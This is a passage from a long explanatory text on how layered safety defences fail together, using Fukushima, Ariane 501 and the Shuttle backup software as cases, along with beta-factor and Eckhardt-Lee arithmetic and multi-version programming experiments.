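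Three generators survived the flood, but only one, at Unit 6, went on supplying power. The other two, which belonged to Units 2 and 4, were air-cooled and undamaged, but the switchgear they fed was under water. Checking the generators alone would have overstated how much backup power was available.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament, the Diet, argued that the tsunami had not caused the loss of one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems, and raised the possibility that the earthquake had caused a coolant leak. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) examined both points. It calculated that a leak small enough to escape notice would have released at most 2.3 of the reactor's 205 cubic metres of coolant in ten hours, and concluded that this could not have damaged the core if power and the other safety functions had been working.

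The batteries were there to cover a gap in the power supply, and the designers expected them to last about eight hours. Japanese rules assumed that any gap would be short, which in practice meant half an hour or less. A 1990 design guide told companies that they need not consider a long loss of power, because they could expect the transmission lines or the emergency supply to be repaired. Eight hours therefore looked generous, but outside power did not reach any of the three damaged reactors until 20 March, nine days after the tsunami.

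| Reactor | Batteries | Cooling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Flooded at once | Effectively stopped when the tsunami struck | Fuel melting by that evening, explosion on 12 March |
| Unit 2 | Flooded at once | One steam-driven pump ran for nearly three days | Fuel melting from the evening of 14 March |
| Unit 3 | Survived, and lasted well beyond eight hours | Steam-driven pumps ran until early on 13 March | Fuel melting on 13 March, explosion on 14 March |

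Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam rose into tanks of water, condensed and ran back to the reactor. The operators had been switching the system on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it happened to be off when the flood came. Then the battery power failed. The designers had set the system's valves to close if their controls lost power, because that could mean a pipe had broken. This was a sensible precaution against a leak, but it cut off the cooling in a blackout.

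The operators could not see what had happened because the control room had lost its instruments and most of its lights. For hours, managers in the plant's emergency centre believed that the system was working. When staff restored a water-level gauge that evening, it showed the fuel safely covered. By then the fuel was probably exposed, and the heat had made the gauge misread. International House of Japan (2026) quotes an inquiry that also criticised how people shared information during the accident and found that staff took important steps without direction from senior colleagues.

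At Unit 2, an operator had restarted a steam-driven pump a minute or two before the power failed. It ran for almost three days with nobody able to control it, far longer than anyone had reason to expect. This delayed Unit 2's meltdown, but the staff had difficulty using the extra time. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables that workers had just laid to bring power to Unit 2, and another at Unit 3 damaged the fire engines and hoses they had prepared for pumping in seawater.

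Unit 3 came closest to the situation the designers had in mind. Its batteries sat slightly higher and stayed dry, and the staff made them last by switching off nonessential equipment. Cooling continued for about 35 hours. Early on 13 March, the operators shut down the last steam-driven pump because they feared it would break, and they intended to switch to a fire pump. The fire pump could inject water only when the reactor's pressure was low, and the batteries no longer had enough charge to open the valves that would have lowered it. Nearly seven hours passed before water reached the reactor again.

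Larger batteries in the same places would therefore have helped Unit 3 but not Units 1 and 2, where the batteries failed within minutes. The assumption that eight hours of power would be enough did less damage than the assumption that the battery rooms would stay dry. TEPCO had some warning that they might not. In 2008 its engineers produced a trial calculation of a tsunami reaching 15.7 metres, but the company did not act on it before 2011.

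Units 5 and 6 show how small a difference might have prevented the meltdowns at the other reactors. The surviving air-cooled generator at Unit 6 stood on higher ground, and its switchgear stayed dry. Staff ran a cable from it to Unit 5, and both reactors cooled down safely.

### What nuclear engineers mean by independent levels

Fukushima Daiichi had all five levels of the IAEA's scheme, from cautious design to emergency response outside the plant. The IAEA defines each level by its objective and the means of achieving it. Each level at Fukushima also depended on assumptions about the conditions that would exist when it was needed.

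| Level | Task | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | The sea would rise by about 6 metres at most | It reached about 15 |
| 2 | Correct deviations | Shutdown systems would survive an earthquake | They did |
| 3 | Handle accidents within the design basis | A total loss of power would be short | It lasted for days |
| 4 | Control a severe accident | One reactor at a time would be in trouble | Three melted down |
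| 5 | Protect people outside the plant | The surrounding region would be intact | An earthquake and tsunami had devastated it |

Yukiya Amano, then director general of the IAEA, described the assumptions at levels 3, 4 and 5 in his foreword to the agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). He wrote that nobody had considered a crisis at several reactors on one site, and that plans made too little provision for a nuclear accident during a natural disaster. The workers had to improvise, with no training for such conditions and often without suitable equipment. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

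In its 1996 account of defence in depth, the IAEA set the objective that a failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several, should not spread and endanger later levels. It named independence between levels as a key element in achieving this. Interpreted strictly, independence means that level 4 should work as well after level 3 has failed as it would have before, which is the same condition the product rule requires.

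Engineers usually pursue independence by separating equipment. They give different levels their own pumps, cables and power supplies, and put them in different rooms, so that a fault in one cannot easily reach another. This separation is valuable but does not always protect against changes in conditions. A plan for severe accidents might use none of level 3's pumps and still assume that the staff can read the instruments, walk across the site and concentrate on one reactor.

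The IAEA reviewed its safety standards after the accident and adopted what Amano called "a few amendments". Those for power plant design came in a 2016 revision of the main standard, which requires the levels of defence to be independent as far as practicable, so that the failure of one does not make another less effective. In particular, the equipment for dealing with melted fuel should be independent of the ordinary safety systems as far as practicable.

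Other changes correspond closely to the events of 2011. Designs must include an alternate power source for accidents beyond the original design basis, and connections for portable equipment. Each reactor on a shared site must have its own safety systems and its own features for severe accidents. Designers must also leave a margin for natural hazards worse than the ones they planned for, at least in the equipment needed to prevent a large release.

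"As far as is practicable" gives designers considerable latitude, but a standard probably needs the phrase, because all five levels protect the same reactor on the same site and the same staff work at several of them. The revision calls for designers to reduce the dependence between levels, which does not justify multiplying the levels' failure rates as if they were independent.

### Designing for the failure of the layer in front

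An engineer might fairly object that no layer can be ready for every failure of the layers before it. Pumps able to return Lake Pontchartrain's floodwater to the lake would be very expensive and would stand idle for decades. If every level of a nuclear plant's defence had to withstand any natural hazard by itself, the earlier levels would serve no purpose. Designers have to make some assumptions, and after an accident it is always easy to find the one they should not have made.

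A designer can find out what happens when an assumption is false without building anything to prevent it, although the objection is right about capacity. The cheapest response is to write down the assumption and its consequence. For the pumps on the 17th Street Canal, the entry might have read, "We assume that the canal walls are intact. If they break, the water pumped out will return to the city." For the batteries at Fukushima, it might have read, "We assume that the room is dry and that other power returns within eight hours. If either assumption is false, the operators lose their instruments and control of the valves."

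The number of such entries need not grow without limit. A plant can lose all electric power in countless ways, including some that nobody has imagined, but its condition without power is much the same in all of them. Designers at Fukushima could ask what the staff would do with no power for a day even without predicting a 13-metre wave. The European Union's nuclear regulators took this approach in their "stress tests" after 2011, telling operators to assume that the lines of defence failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and to work out how long the plant would have before the fuel was damaged. Amano's foreword describes similar reassessments in other countries and the extra backup power and water supplies that followed.

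Recording an assumption is not enough if the entry leaves out what happens when the assumption fails. Japan's 1990 guide stated its assumption about power and gave a reason for it, but it used the expected repairs as grounds for not examining a long blackout at all. Designers therefore had no need to find out how bad one would be. A written assumption can do harm in this way when people treat it as a reason not to investigate further.

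The Army Corps did better in New Orleans after the flood. IPET's *Maps with 0%, 50% and 100% Pumping* covers eight drainage areas in and around the city and shows the flooding to expect in each if the pumps work fully, at half capacity or not at all. A resident or an official can compare the maps to see how much an area's safety depends on the pumps. The Corps could draw the maps without first determining how likely the pumps were to fail.

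ENR's *Katrina Disaster, Risk Study Ends Monumental Work* reports the main result of the task force's final risk study, in 2009. The rebuilt defences should cut the probability of death from flooding by 97%, and direct property damage by 93%, compared with conditions during Katrina, provided that the pumps achieve at least half of their rated capacity. Far less than half was running in 2005, so the next map to look at is the one for 0% pump capacity.

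Writing an assumption down does not make anyone act on it, as TEPCO's unused calculation of a 15.7-metre wave shows. INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety institute, concluded in 2012 that TEPCO might have coped better with the tsunami if its safety culture had encouraged people to question assumptions (quoted by International House of Japan). A document is a poor substitute for that kind of culture, but an entry that gives the consequence of a wrong assumption at least lets a manager see what is at stake, and often suggests a remedy far cheaper than a second layer built for everything. At Fukushima Daiichi, watertight doors on the battery rooms, or another set of batteries and switchgear on higher ground, would have cost very little compared with the plant.

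## Single causes that disable several layers

At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood disabled generators, batteries and switchgear within minutes. The batteries did not fail because the generators had failed, since the water would have ruined them either way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components or layers. (Many of them use "common-mode failure" for the same thing, though strictly it means that the components fail in the same way.)

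### What layers can share

Some shared causes are easy to find on a plan of the building. Two layers may draw power from the same panel or stand in the same room, so a power cut or a fire can stop both. It is harder to see that layers share a maintenance crew, a sensor, a piece of software or the specification their designers worked from. In the office, the filter and the employee might both check senders against one list of approved suppliers. If a fraudster gets onto the list, the filter passes the false invoice and the employee pays it, although both have worked as intended.

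Many of the known cases come from nuclear plants. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, describe the breakers that were supposed to shut down the reactor at Salem, in New Jersey, when the voltage fell. Nobody had lubricated the pivots in the breakers, and the springs were too weak to move them without lubrication. Every breaker had the same mechanism, so none would have opened on low voltage. In another group of cases, water in a drain volume could keep control rods from entering the reactor, and at one plant 76 of 185 supposedly independent rods failed to go in fully. The water-level monitors could also fail together. At one plant with four monitoring channels, the ultrasonic detectors made poor contact with the pipe and the expected alarms never came.

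*The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database to which nuclear authorities in nine countries contribute. In 173 of the database's 2,197 events, every redundant component failed. The main causes of these complete failures were human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects. The same staff often maintain every copy of a component using the same procedure, so they can repeat one mistake on all of them. Chatri and colleagues suggest giving the work to different people, which is cheaper than buying a different kind of pump.

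A common-cause failure disables several layers directly, rather than spreading from one layer to the next. If a power cut stops both the filter and the employee's computer, a spare battery for the filter would not keep the computer running. Keeping the filter running would help if the employee's layer failed only because the broken filter let through too many messages. Extra capacity in the second layer can also stop such an overload from spreading, but a shared cause calls for removing whatever the layers share, or making them different enough that one cause is unlikely to disable both.

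Whether a failure counts as spreading between components or as a shared cause depends partly on where an analyst draws a component's boundary. If one electrical panel feeds two pumps, its failure spreads to each pump, but it is also a cause that the pumps share. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), which estimates common-cause rates for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), excludes failures that come from equipment outside the component's boundary. Analysts are supposed to model the panel separately, and anyone who uses the published rates without doing so will leave it out altogether.

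### The beta factor

The simplest way to include shared causes in the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. Let q be the probability that a component fails when needed, and let β, the beta factor, be the share of those failures whose cause disables its redundant partners too. The component then fails from a shared cause with probability βq and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)q. Two identical copies both fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for its own reasons:

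P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β)q]² + βq

(The formula is approximate because it counts twice the rare occasions on which both things happen.) If each copy fails 1 time in 100 and 5% of failures are shared, then q = 0.01 and β = 0.05:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.0095² + 0.0005 = 0.00059

The chance that both copies fail is 5.9 in 10,000, whereas the product rule gives 1 in 10,000. The first copy has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and dividing 5.9 in 10,000 by that gives 5.9%. So if the first copy fails, the second has a 5.9% chance of failing too, instead of 1%.

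Adding more copies barely helps:

| Copies | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 5.0 in 10,000 |

The model assumes that a shared cause disables every copy, however many there are. Extra copies shrink only the first term of the formula, so the total can never fall below βq, which here is 5 in 10,000. Halving β would reduce the total for two copies to about 3.5 in 10,000, lower than any number of extra copies could achieve.

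Better components help less than the product rule predicts. If each copy fails 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the rule predicts a hundredfold improvement for a pair. With β still at 5%, the improvement is only about twelvefold, because the shared term shrinks only in proportion to q. The product rule therefore underestimates the pair's failure probability by a factor of about fifty for the better components, compared with six for the poorer ones.

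### Larger groups and the data behind the figures

A shared cause may disable only some of the copies, as when a bad batch of bearings stops two pumps out of three. The multiple Greek letter model allows for this by adding a parameter for each further copy. It keeps β and adds γ, the probability that a cause that has disabled one copy and at least one other will also disable a third. For three copies, the floor becomes βγq.

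The alpha-factor model describes the same possibilities in a form that is easier to estimate from records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define it as a ratio of counts:

αₖ = (failure events that disable exactly k components) ÷ (all failure events)

Suppose a plant's pairs of pumps have had 100 failure events, of which 98 disabled one pump and 2 disabled both. Then α₂, the fraction of events that disabled both pumps, is 2%. Those events produced 102 pump failures, 4 of them shared, so β, the fraction of pump failures that were shared, is about 4%. An analyst who mistook α₂ for β would roughly halve the estimated risk from shared causes.

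These figures are typical. Ma and Kvarfordt give a general α₂ of about 2% for pairs of components in American nuclear plants, based on events from 1997 to 2015. For groups of three, about 0.5% of failure events disabled all three. If three copies with these parameters each fail 1 time in 100, all three fail together about 1.4 times in 10,000. A third copy therefore reduces the risk more than the beta-factor model implies, but the probability that all three fail is still about 140 times the 1 in a million given by the product rule.

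The general figures average over large differences between components and causes. The highest α₂ that Ma and Kvarfordt list is 15%, for extreme conditions that clog the moving screens at a plant's water intake. For pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues put α₂ at about 1% across all causes but 3.5% for environmental ones. An average β could badly mislead a designer whose main worry is storms or floods.

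Engineers without failure records often use a checklist to estimate β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, awards points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies, staff training and control of the environment. The total score corresponds to a β of roughly 0.5% to 5% for control electronics, and 1% to 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves. The scores are based largely on engineering judgement. The checklist also makes designers consider what their components share, which may be more useful than the estimate.

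Failure records give less certainty than one might hope, even for motor-driven pumps, which are among the most common components in a nuclear plant. In fifteen years of data on these pumps failing to start, Ma and Kvarfordt found about 340 independent failures but only four common-cause events. They estimate α₂ at 1.1%, with a 90% range of 0.17% to 2.6%, so the top of the range is about fifteen times the bottom.

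The analysts' revision of their figures for steam-driven emergency feedwater pumps shows that an estimate for a rarer component can rest on very little data. Only five plants had two or more of these pumps. The first version of the report had wrongly included plants with a single pump, which cannot have two fail together. Removing those plants took about 60 independent failures out of the data on pumps failing to start and raised α₂ from 0.6% to 2%. The remaining data contained no failures, independent or joint, so the new estimate was the general figure that the analysts had started from.

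The shortage of data is getting worse because common-cause events are becoming rarer. American plants recorded 164 of them from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and every component in the group failed completely in just two of those 13. Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become steadily harder to make and may need a new method. Pooling data from several countries helps, but Chatri and colleagues point out that countries differ in their equipment and in which minor faults plants have to report.

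### Layers that are not alike

The beta factor suits identical components because they have the same failure probability, and β is a fraction of it. Successive layers usually have different failure probabilities. Suppose the first layer fails 1 time in 10, the second fails 1 time in 1,000, and β is 5%. Applied to the first layer, that β would give 5 shared failures in 1,000, which is five times the second layer's total.

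A safer approach is to estimate the probability c that a shared cause disables both layers. If the layers' total failure probabilities are q₁ and q₂, then:

P(both fail) ≈ c + (q₁ − c)(q₂ − c)

Here c cannot be larger than the smaller of q₁ and q₂. Some engineers set c to β times the smaller, which gives a combined failure probability of about 1.4 in 10,000 in this example. Others use β times the geometric mean, √(q₁q₂), which gives about 5.5 in 10,000. The results differ by a factor of nearly four, and neither convention has a strong theoretical justification.

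Data can't yet show how often a single cause disables different kinds of layer, because the databases mostly cover similar components doing the same job in the same system. Of the 2,197 events that Chatri and colleagues count, only nine involved different types of component, often through electrical power systems or connected pipes. There is no table of beta factors for a spam filter and an employee, or for a flood wall and a pump. For such pairs, it is better to list the causes that could disable both, estimate how likely each one is, and multiply the remaining failure rates only within a given set of conditions, as in the example of the two actors.

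Even a good estimate of c covers only part of the dependence between layers in series. The beta-factor model leaves out cases where the second layer is in working order but is overloaded or faces demands it was not designed for. Two identical pumps in parallel are less exposed to those problems, provided each can carry the full load. An engineer who applies a β from pumps to successive layers will probably underestimate how often the second layer fails after the first.

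### Ariane 501

Identical copies can protect well against wear, since two bearings rarely wear out together. Wyman and Johnson note that even shared hardware faults tend to appear at different times, because manufacture, surroundings and use vary slightly between copies. Strict quality control can reduce this variation. When the faults do appear at different times, staff may find the first failure and fix the other copies before they fail. Software copies do not vary in this way, so two computers that run the same program on the same inputs will reach the same mistake at almost the same moment.

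A single cause disabled both inertial reference units on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The units measured the rocket's orientation and movement, and they had the same hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over if the active unit failed.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that served no purpose in flight. It aligned the units on the launch pad but kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, the extra running time let controllers resume a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

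Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so one of the values that this function calculated grew far larger than before. The software tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767, and the conversion failed. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80% and partly because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was not true of the value that caused the failure.

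The rocket might have survived the failed conversion if the specification had not required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed a moment later for the same reason (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023, *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*). The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

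The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks in one unit, shutting that unit down and using the other is a good response. The inquiry board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only failures of this kind. But this fault was a design error in both units, so the rule shut down two units that the board described as "still healthy". In the beta-factor model, β for this fault was 1, and any additional identical units would have shut down as well.

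The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. When engineers simulated the whole flight, they used software stand-ins for the two units.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists changes that include switching off the alignment function after lift-off, running only necessary software in flight, and requiring every sensor to keep sending its best available data. The last change is the most general because it limits the damage from unforeseen errors.

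A backup with separately written software might have saved the flight, because its programmers might have protected the conversion. But if they had worked from the same specification, they would also have lacked the trajectory and been instructed to make the backup shut down after an error.

### The Space Shuttle's backup software

The Space Shuttle had five general-purpose computers, four of which ran the same primary flight software. If one of the four failed, the mission could continue, and after a second failure the crew could still return safely. But a programming error could stop all four at once and turn the orbiter into "an inert mass of tiles, wires, and airframe", in the words of John Garman, a senior manager of NASA's spacecraft software. NASA therefore had a different team design and write a backup program for the fifth computer, which the crew could switch to.

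*Software System Safety* (Uber, 1988) draws on Garman's account of the first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle, on 10 April 1981. Twenty minutes before launch, the backup software failed to start, and NASA postponed the flight. The fault was in the primary software, where it had gone unnoticed for over a year.

To be ready to take over, the backup had to follow the sensor data that the primary software collected. If the data seemed inconsistent, the backup stopped reading them, so that a faulty primary system could not corrupt it. The backup ran its tasks on a fixed schedule, while the primary software ran them by priority. Programmers therefore had to make the primary software imitate a fixed schedule, but they did this for only some of its tasks.

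At startup, the primary software calculated a starting time and compared it with a queue of timed tasks that was supposed to be empty. When the queue contained a leftover delay, as it sometimes did, the calculated time appeared to have passed already, and some tasks started out of step with the rest. The backup received sensor data at the wrong times and rejected them, as its designers had intended. The mismatch became possible about a year before the launch, when somebody lengthened the delay to solve an unrelated problem. Engineers had already finished much of the testing by then.

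Wyman and Johnson instead say that the four main computers appeared to fail a few minutes before launch. Uber's version is probably more reliable, because Garman was closely involved and described the fault in detail. In both accounts, the cause was a synchronisation problem.

The backup had detected a real fault, but the fault would probably not have existed without the backup. Uber calls the incident an indirect result of building the backup, and asks whether NASA should have spent the money on more design and testing of the primary software. The delay did no harm, and one incident isn't enough to tell whether the backup made the Shuttle safer overall. The backup might have saved a crew from an error in the primary software that never came to light.

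With the figures used earlier, replacing one of two identical copies with a fully independent one would reduce the chance of both failing from 5.9 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The extra complexity outweighs this gain if the equipment that connects and coordinates the two unlike copies disables both more than 4.9 times in 10,000.

Self-testing can add faults in a similar way. At the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida, several redundant controllers regularly tested themselves. They were supposed to stop testing and return to normal operation if a demand arrived, but a programming error prevented this. A demand came when all of them were in self-test mode, though it was only a test by the plant's staff.

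### Protecting against shared software faults

Shared software faults have continued to appear in systems with long records of good service. Ashmore and colleagues at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describe an outage at NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK. A fault shut down the main flight server, and the standby shut down too because it ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and used manual braking to stop the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on 8.7 million flights without another known case.

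Digital systems may also run many functions on the same computers and data links, whereas older analogue controls usually had separate circuits for separate functions. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* describes an earlier review of 97 digital failures that American nuclear plants reported between 2005 and 2016. The reviewers classed 18 of them as actual or potential common-cause failures. That share isn't comparable with the 2% typical of pairs of plant components, because the 18 include events that only might have affected several components.

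Ashmore and colleagues found no agreed way to judge how well a design is protected against shared software faults, so they proposed eleven criteria. One concerns the quality of the development process. Five concern the kind of input or outside influence that triggers the fault, and the other five concern the output that results, such as no answer at all or a wrong answer that nobody recognises as wrong. They then rated eight protections against the criteria. Some of their ratings are as follows:

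| Kind of failure | Protections rated most useful |
|---|---|
| A particular input value triggers the fault | Giving each copy different data |
| A brief, unusual condition triggers it, such as crossing the equator | Detecting the failure and restarting |
| A lasting, unusual condition triggers it, such as flying upside down | Extensive testing |
| A particular sequence of events triggers it | Different data, separately designed software |
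| Every copy gives a wrong answer that nobody recognises | Extensive testing |

The ratings are subjective, as Ashmore and colleagues acknowledge, and designers shouldn't add them up into a score. They are useful because they link each protection to the faults it can stop. On Ariane 501, the unusual condition lasted, and a restart was impossible because a unit could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight. Extensive testing is the table's recommended protection for such a case, and the inquiry board reached the same conclusion. By contrast, all the computers on a military aircraft once failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had enough momentum and mechanical control to coast until they restarted, and the pilot didn't notice.

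Separately designed software protects well against several kinds of fault, but teams find it hard to keep their work separate. When Boeing tried this on an earlier project that led to the flight controls of the 777, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. The 777's designers relied mainly on different processors and compilers instead. Even programmers who never speak to each other can write programs that fail on the same inputs.

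The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer, with different processors and software. On one flight, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type stopped working, because they contained parts from a batch that could not tolerate the full temperature range. The other type took over. Airbus had designed the differences mainly as a precaution against design errors, but they also protected the aircraft from this combination of heat and faulty parts. The company still did not treat them as a reason to accept lower quality in any of the programs.

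The NRC takes a similar approach to digital protection systems in American reactors. Wyman and Johnson describe its policy, which requires an applicant to assume a common-mode failure during each accident in the plant's safety analysis and work out the consequences. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of performing that function or an equivalent one, with documented reasons why the same fault is unlikely to affect both. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the safety computers. The policy does not require an estimate of β, which would be difficult to make from so few failures.

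## Why separately built layers miss the same cases

Two layers built by separate teams still tend to miss the same cases, because some cases are hard for almost everyone. A good forgery, for example, fools most people who look at it. Even when the first layer is working properly, the second is more likely to miss the few cases that the first lets past.

### How hard cases collect behind the first layer

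In an invented example, 10,000 cases arrive at two layers in series. Of these, 9,000 are easy, and each layer misses 1% of them. The other 1,000 are hard, and each layer misses half of them. The layers share no equipment, and a hard case that gets past the first is no more likely than any other hard case to get past the second.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
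| Getting past the first layer | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Getting past both | 1 | 250 | 251 |

Each layer alone misses 5.9% of all cases, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 0.35%, or 35 cases in 10,000. The actual number is 251, or 2.5%, about seven times the prediction. Hard cases make up 10% of all cases but 85% of those that reach the second layer, so the second layer misses 42.5% of the cases it receives. The arithmetic is the same as for the two actors, with difficulty in place of tainted food.

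The second layer can look much worse than it is. A manager who reviews only the frauds that reached the inbox will find that the employee fell for 42.5% of them, and may decide that the employee is careless. If the filter stopped working, the employee would face the ordinary mix of frauds and would fall for only 5.9%, provided they had enough time to check them. So when the first layer fails completely, the second receives many more cases, but they are easier on average than the few the first layer routinely misses.

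A third layer of the same kind would miss about 125 of the 251 cases that reach it, because nearly all of them are hard and it misses half of the hard cases. The product rule predicts that only two would get through. Each further layer would again only halve the number of cases that get through, even though it stops 94% of cases when used alone.

Selection also affects which improvements are worth paying for. Suppose the office can afford one of two upgrades to the second layer:

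| Second layer | Its miss rate on all cases | Cases that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 5.9% | 251 |
| Upgraded to miss no easy cases | 5.0% | 250 |
| Upgraded to miss 40% of hard cases instead of 50% | 4.9% | 201 |

The first upgrade saves one case in 10,000 and the second saves fifty, because the first layer already stops nearly all the easy cases. The two upgrades would still score almost equally well on an ordinary test of the second layer.

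### Eckhardt and Lee's formula

Real cases come in more than two kinds. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens when difficulty varies in any way. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification and a computer takes the majority answer. The supposed benefit was that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

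As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*, a program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault, so the uncertainty is about which input will arrive next. Eckhardt and Lee added a second uncertainty, about which program the customer gets. They imagined all the programmers who might have taken the job, and asked what share of them would have written a program that gets input x wrong. That share is the difficulty of x, written θ(x).

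Now pick two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Since inputs vary, the overall probability is the average of this over all the inputs that might arrive:

P(both fail) = average of θ²

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives:

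P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule, and the second is the amount by which it falls short. A variance can't be negative, so for programs chosen in this way the product rule is never too pessimistic on average. In the example of easy and hard cases, the average difficulty is 0.059 and the variance is 0.0216:

0.059² + 0.0216 = 0.0035 + 0.0216 = 0.0251

The variance is zero only if every input that ever arrives is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

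Even very reliable programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee showed this with a made-up set of difficulties in which almost 99% of inputs cause no failures and the hardest cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails about 2 times in 10,000. Under the product rule, two such programs would both fail about 4 times in 100 million, but their formula gives about 600 times in 100 million. If one program has failed, the other has a 3% chance of failing too, compared with its usual 0.02%, because nearly all the failures come from the same few difficult inputs.

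When programs share the same difficulties, a majority vote among five fails about a hundred times less often than a single program. If their failures were independent, the vote would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Bringing the failure rate below 1 in a billion would take seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough with independent failures.

Majority voting can also make errors more likely. If 60% of programmers would write a program that mishandles a particular input, a panel of their programs is more likely to get it wrong than a single program, because most of the panel will usually be wrong. A series of layers avoids this problem as long as any one layer can stop a demand by itself, because the layers that fail cannot overrule it.

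The formula gives an average over all pairs of programs that might have been written. A particular pair may do better, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. The formula is also hard to use for prediction. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because engineers struggle to estimate its parameters. To calculate the variance, they would need to know how many other programmers would have made each mistake.

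### Layers with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee's two programmers come from one population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties for the two methods, both programs fail on input x with probability θ₁(x) × θ₂(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

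P(both fail) = (average θ₁) × (average θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be zero or negative. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than the product rule predicts.

Suppose that 10% of cases are still hard for each layer, though not necessarily the same 10%, and that each layer still misses half of its hard cases and 1% of the rest.

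| Overlap between the layers' hard cases | Covariance | Both layers miss | Second layer misses, of those it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0216 | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| What chance would produce | 0 | 0.35% | 5.9% |
| None | −0.0024 | 0.11% | 1.8% |

Every layer in the table misses 5.9% of cases when tested alone, but the worst pair lets through about 23 times as many cases as the best pair.

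A designer who wants a negative covariance needs a second layer that easily catches the cases the first tends to miss. For a spam filter, the hardest frauds to catch may be well-written requests sent from a supplier's real email account after a hacker has taken it over. An employee who reads such a message carefully faces much the same difficulty as the filter. Requiring the employee to telephone the supplier before changing any bank details avoids this difficulty, because the quality of the writing no longer matters. The phone call could be the better second layer even if it is quite bad at catching other kinds of fraud.

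Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same formula to software that one AI model writes and another checks. If both models' difficulties rise with some common underlying difficulty, the covariance cannot be negative. Ghanem therefore recommends adding checks that work differently, such as rule-based program analysers or mathematical proofs that code has a certain property. These checks avoid sharing a language model's blind spots only for the kinds of fault they cover. For example, a proof that a program matches its specification will not reveal errors in the specification itself.

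### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of whether programmers working separately make unrelated mistakes is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of the same program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to examine radar reflections, test them against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

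The students all worked in Pascal from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared their answers with those of a trusted 28th program. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed.

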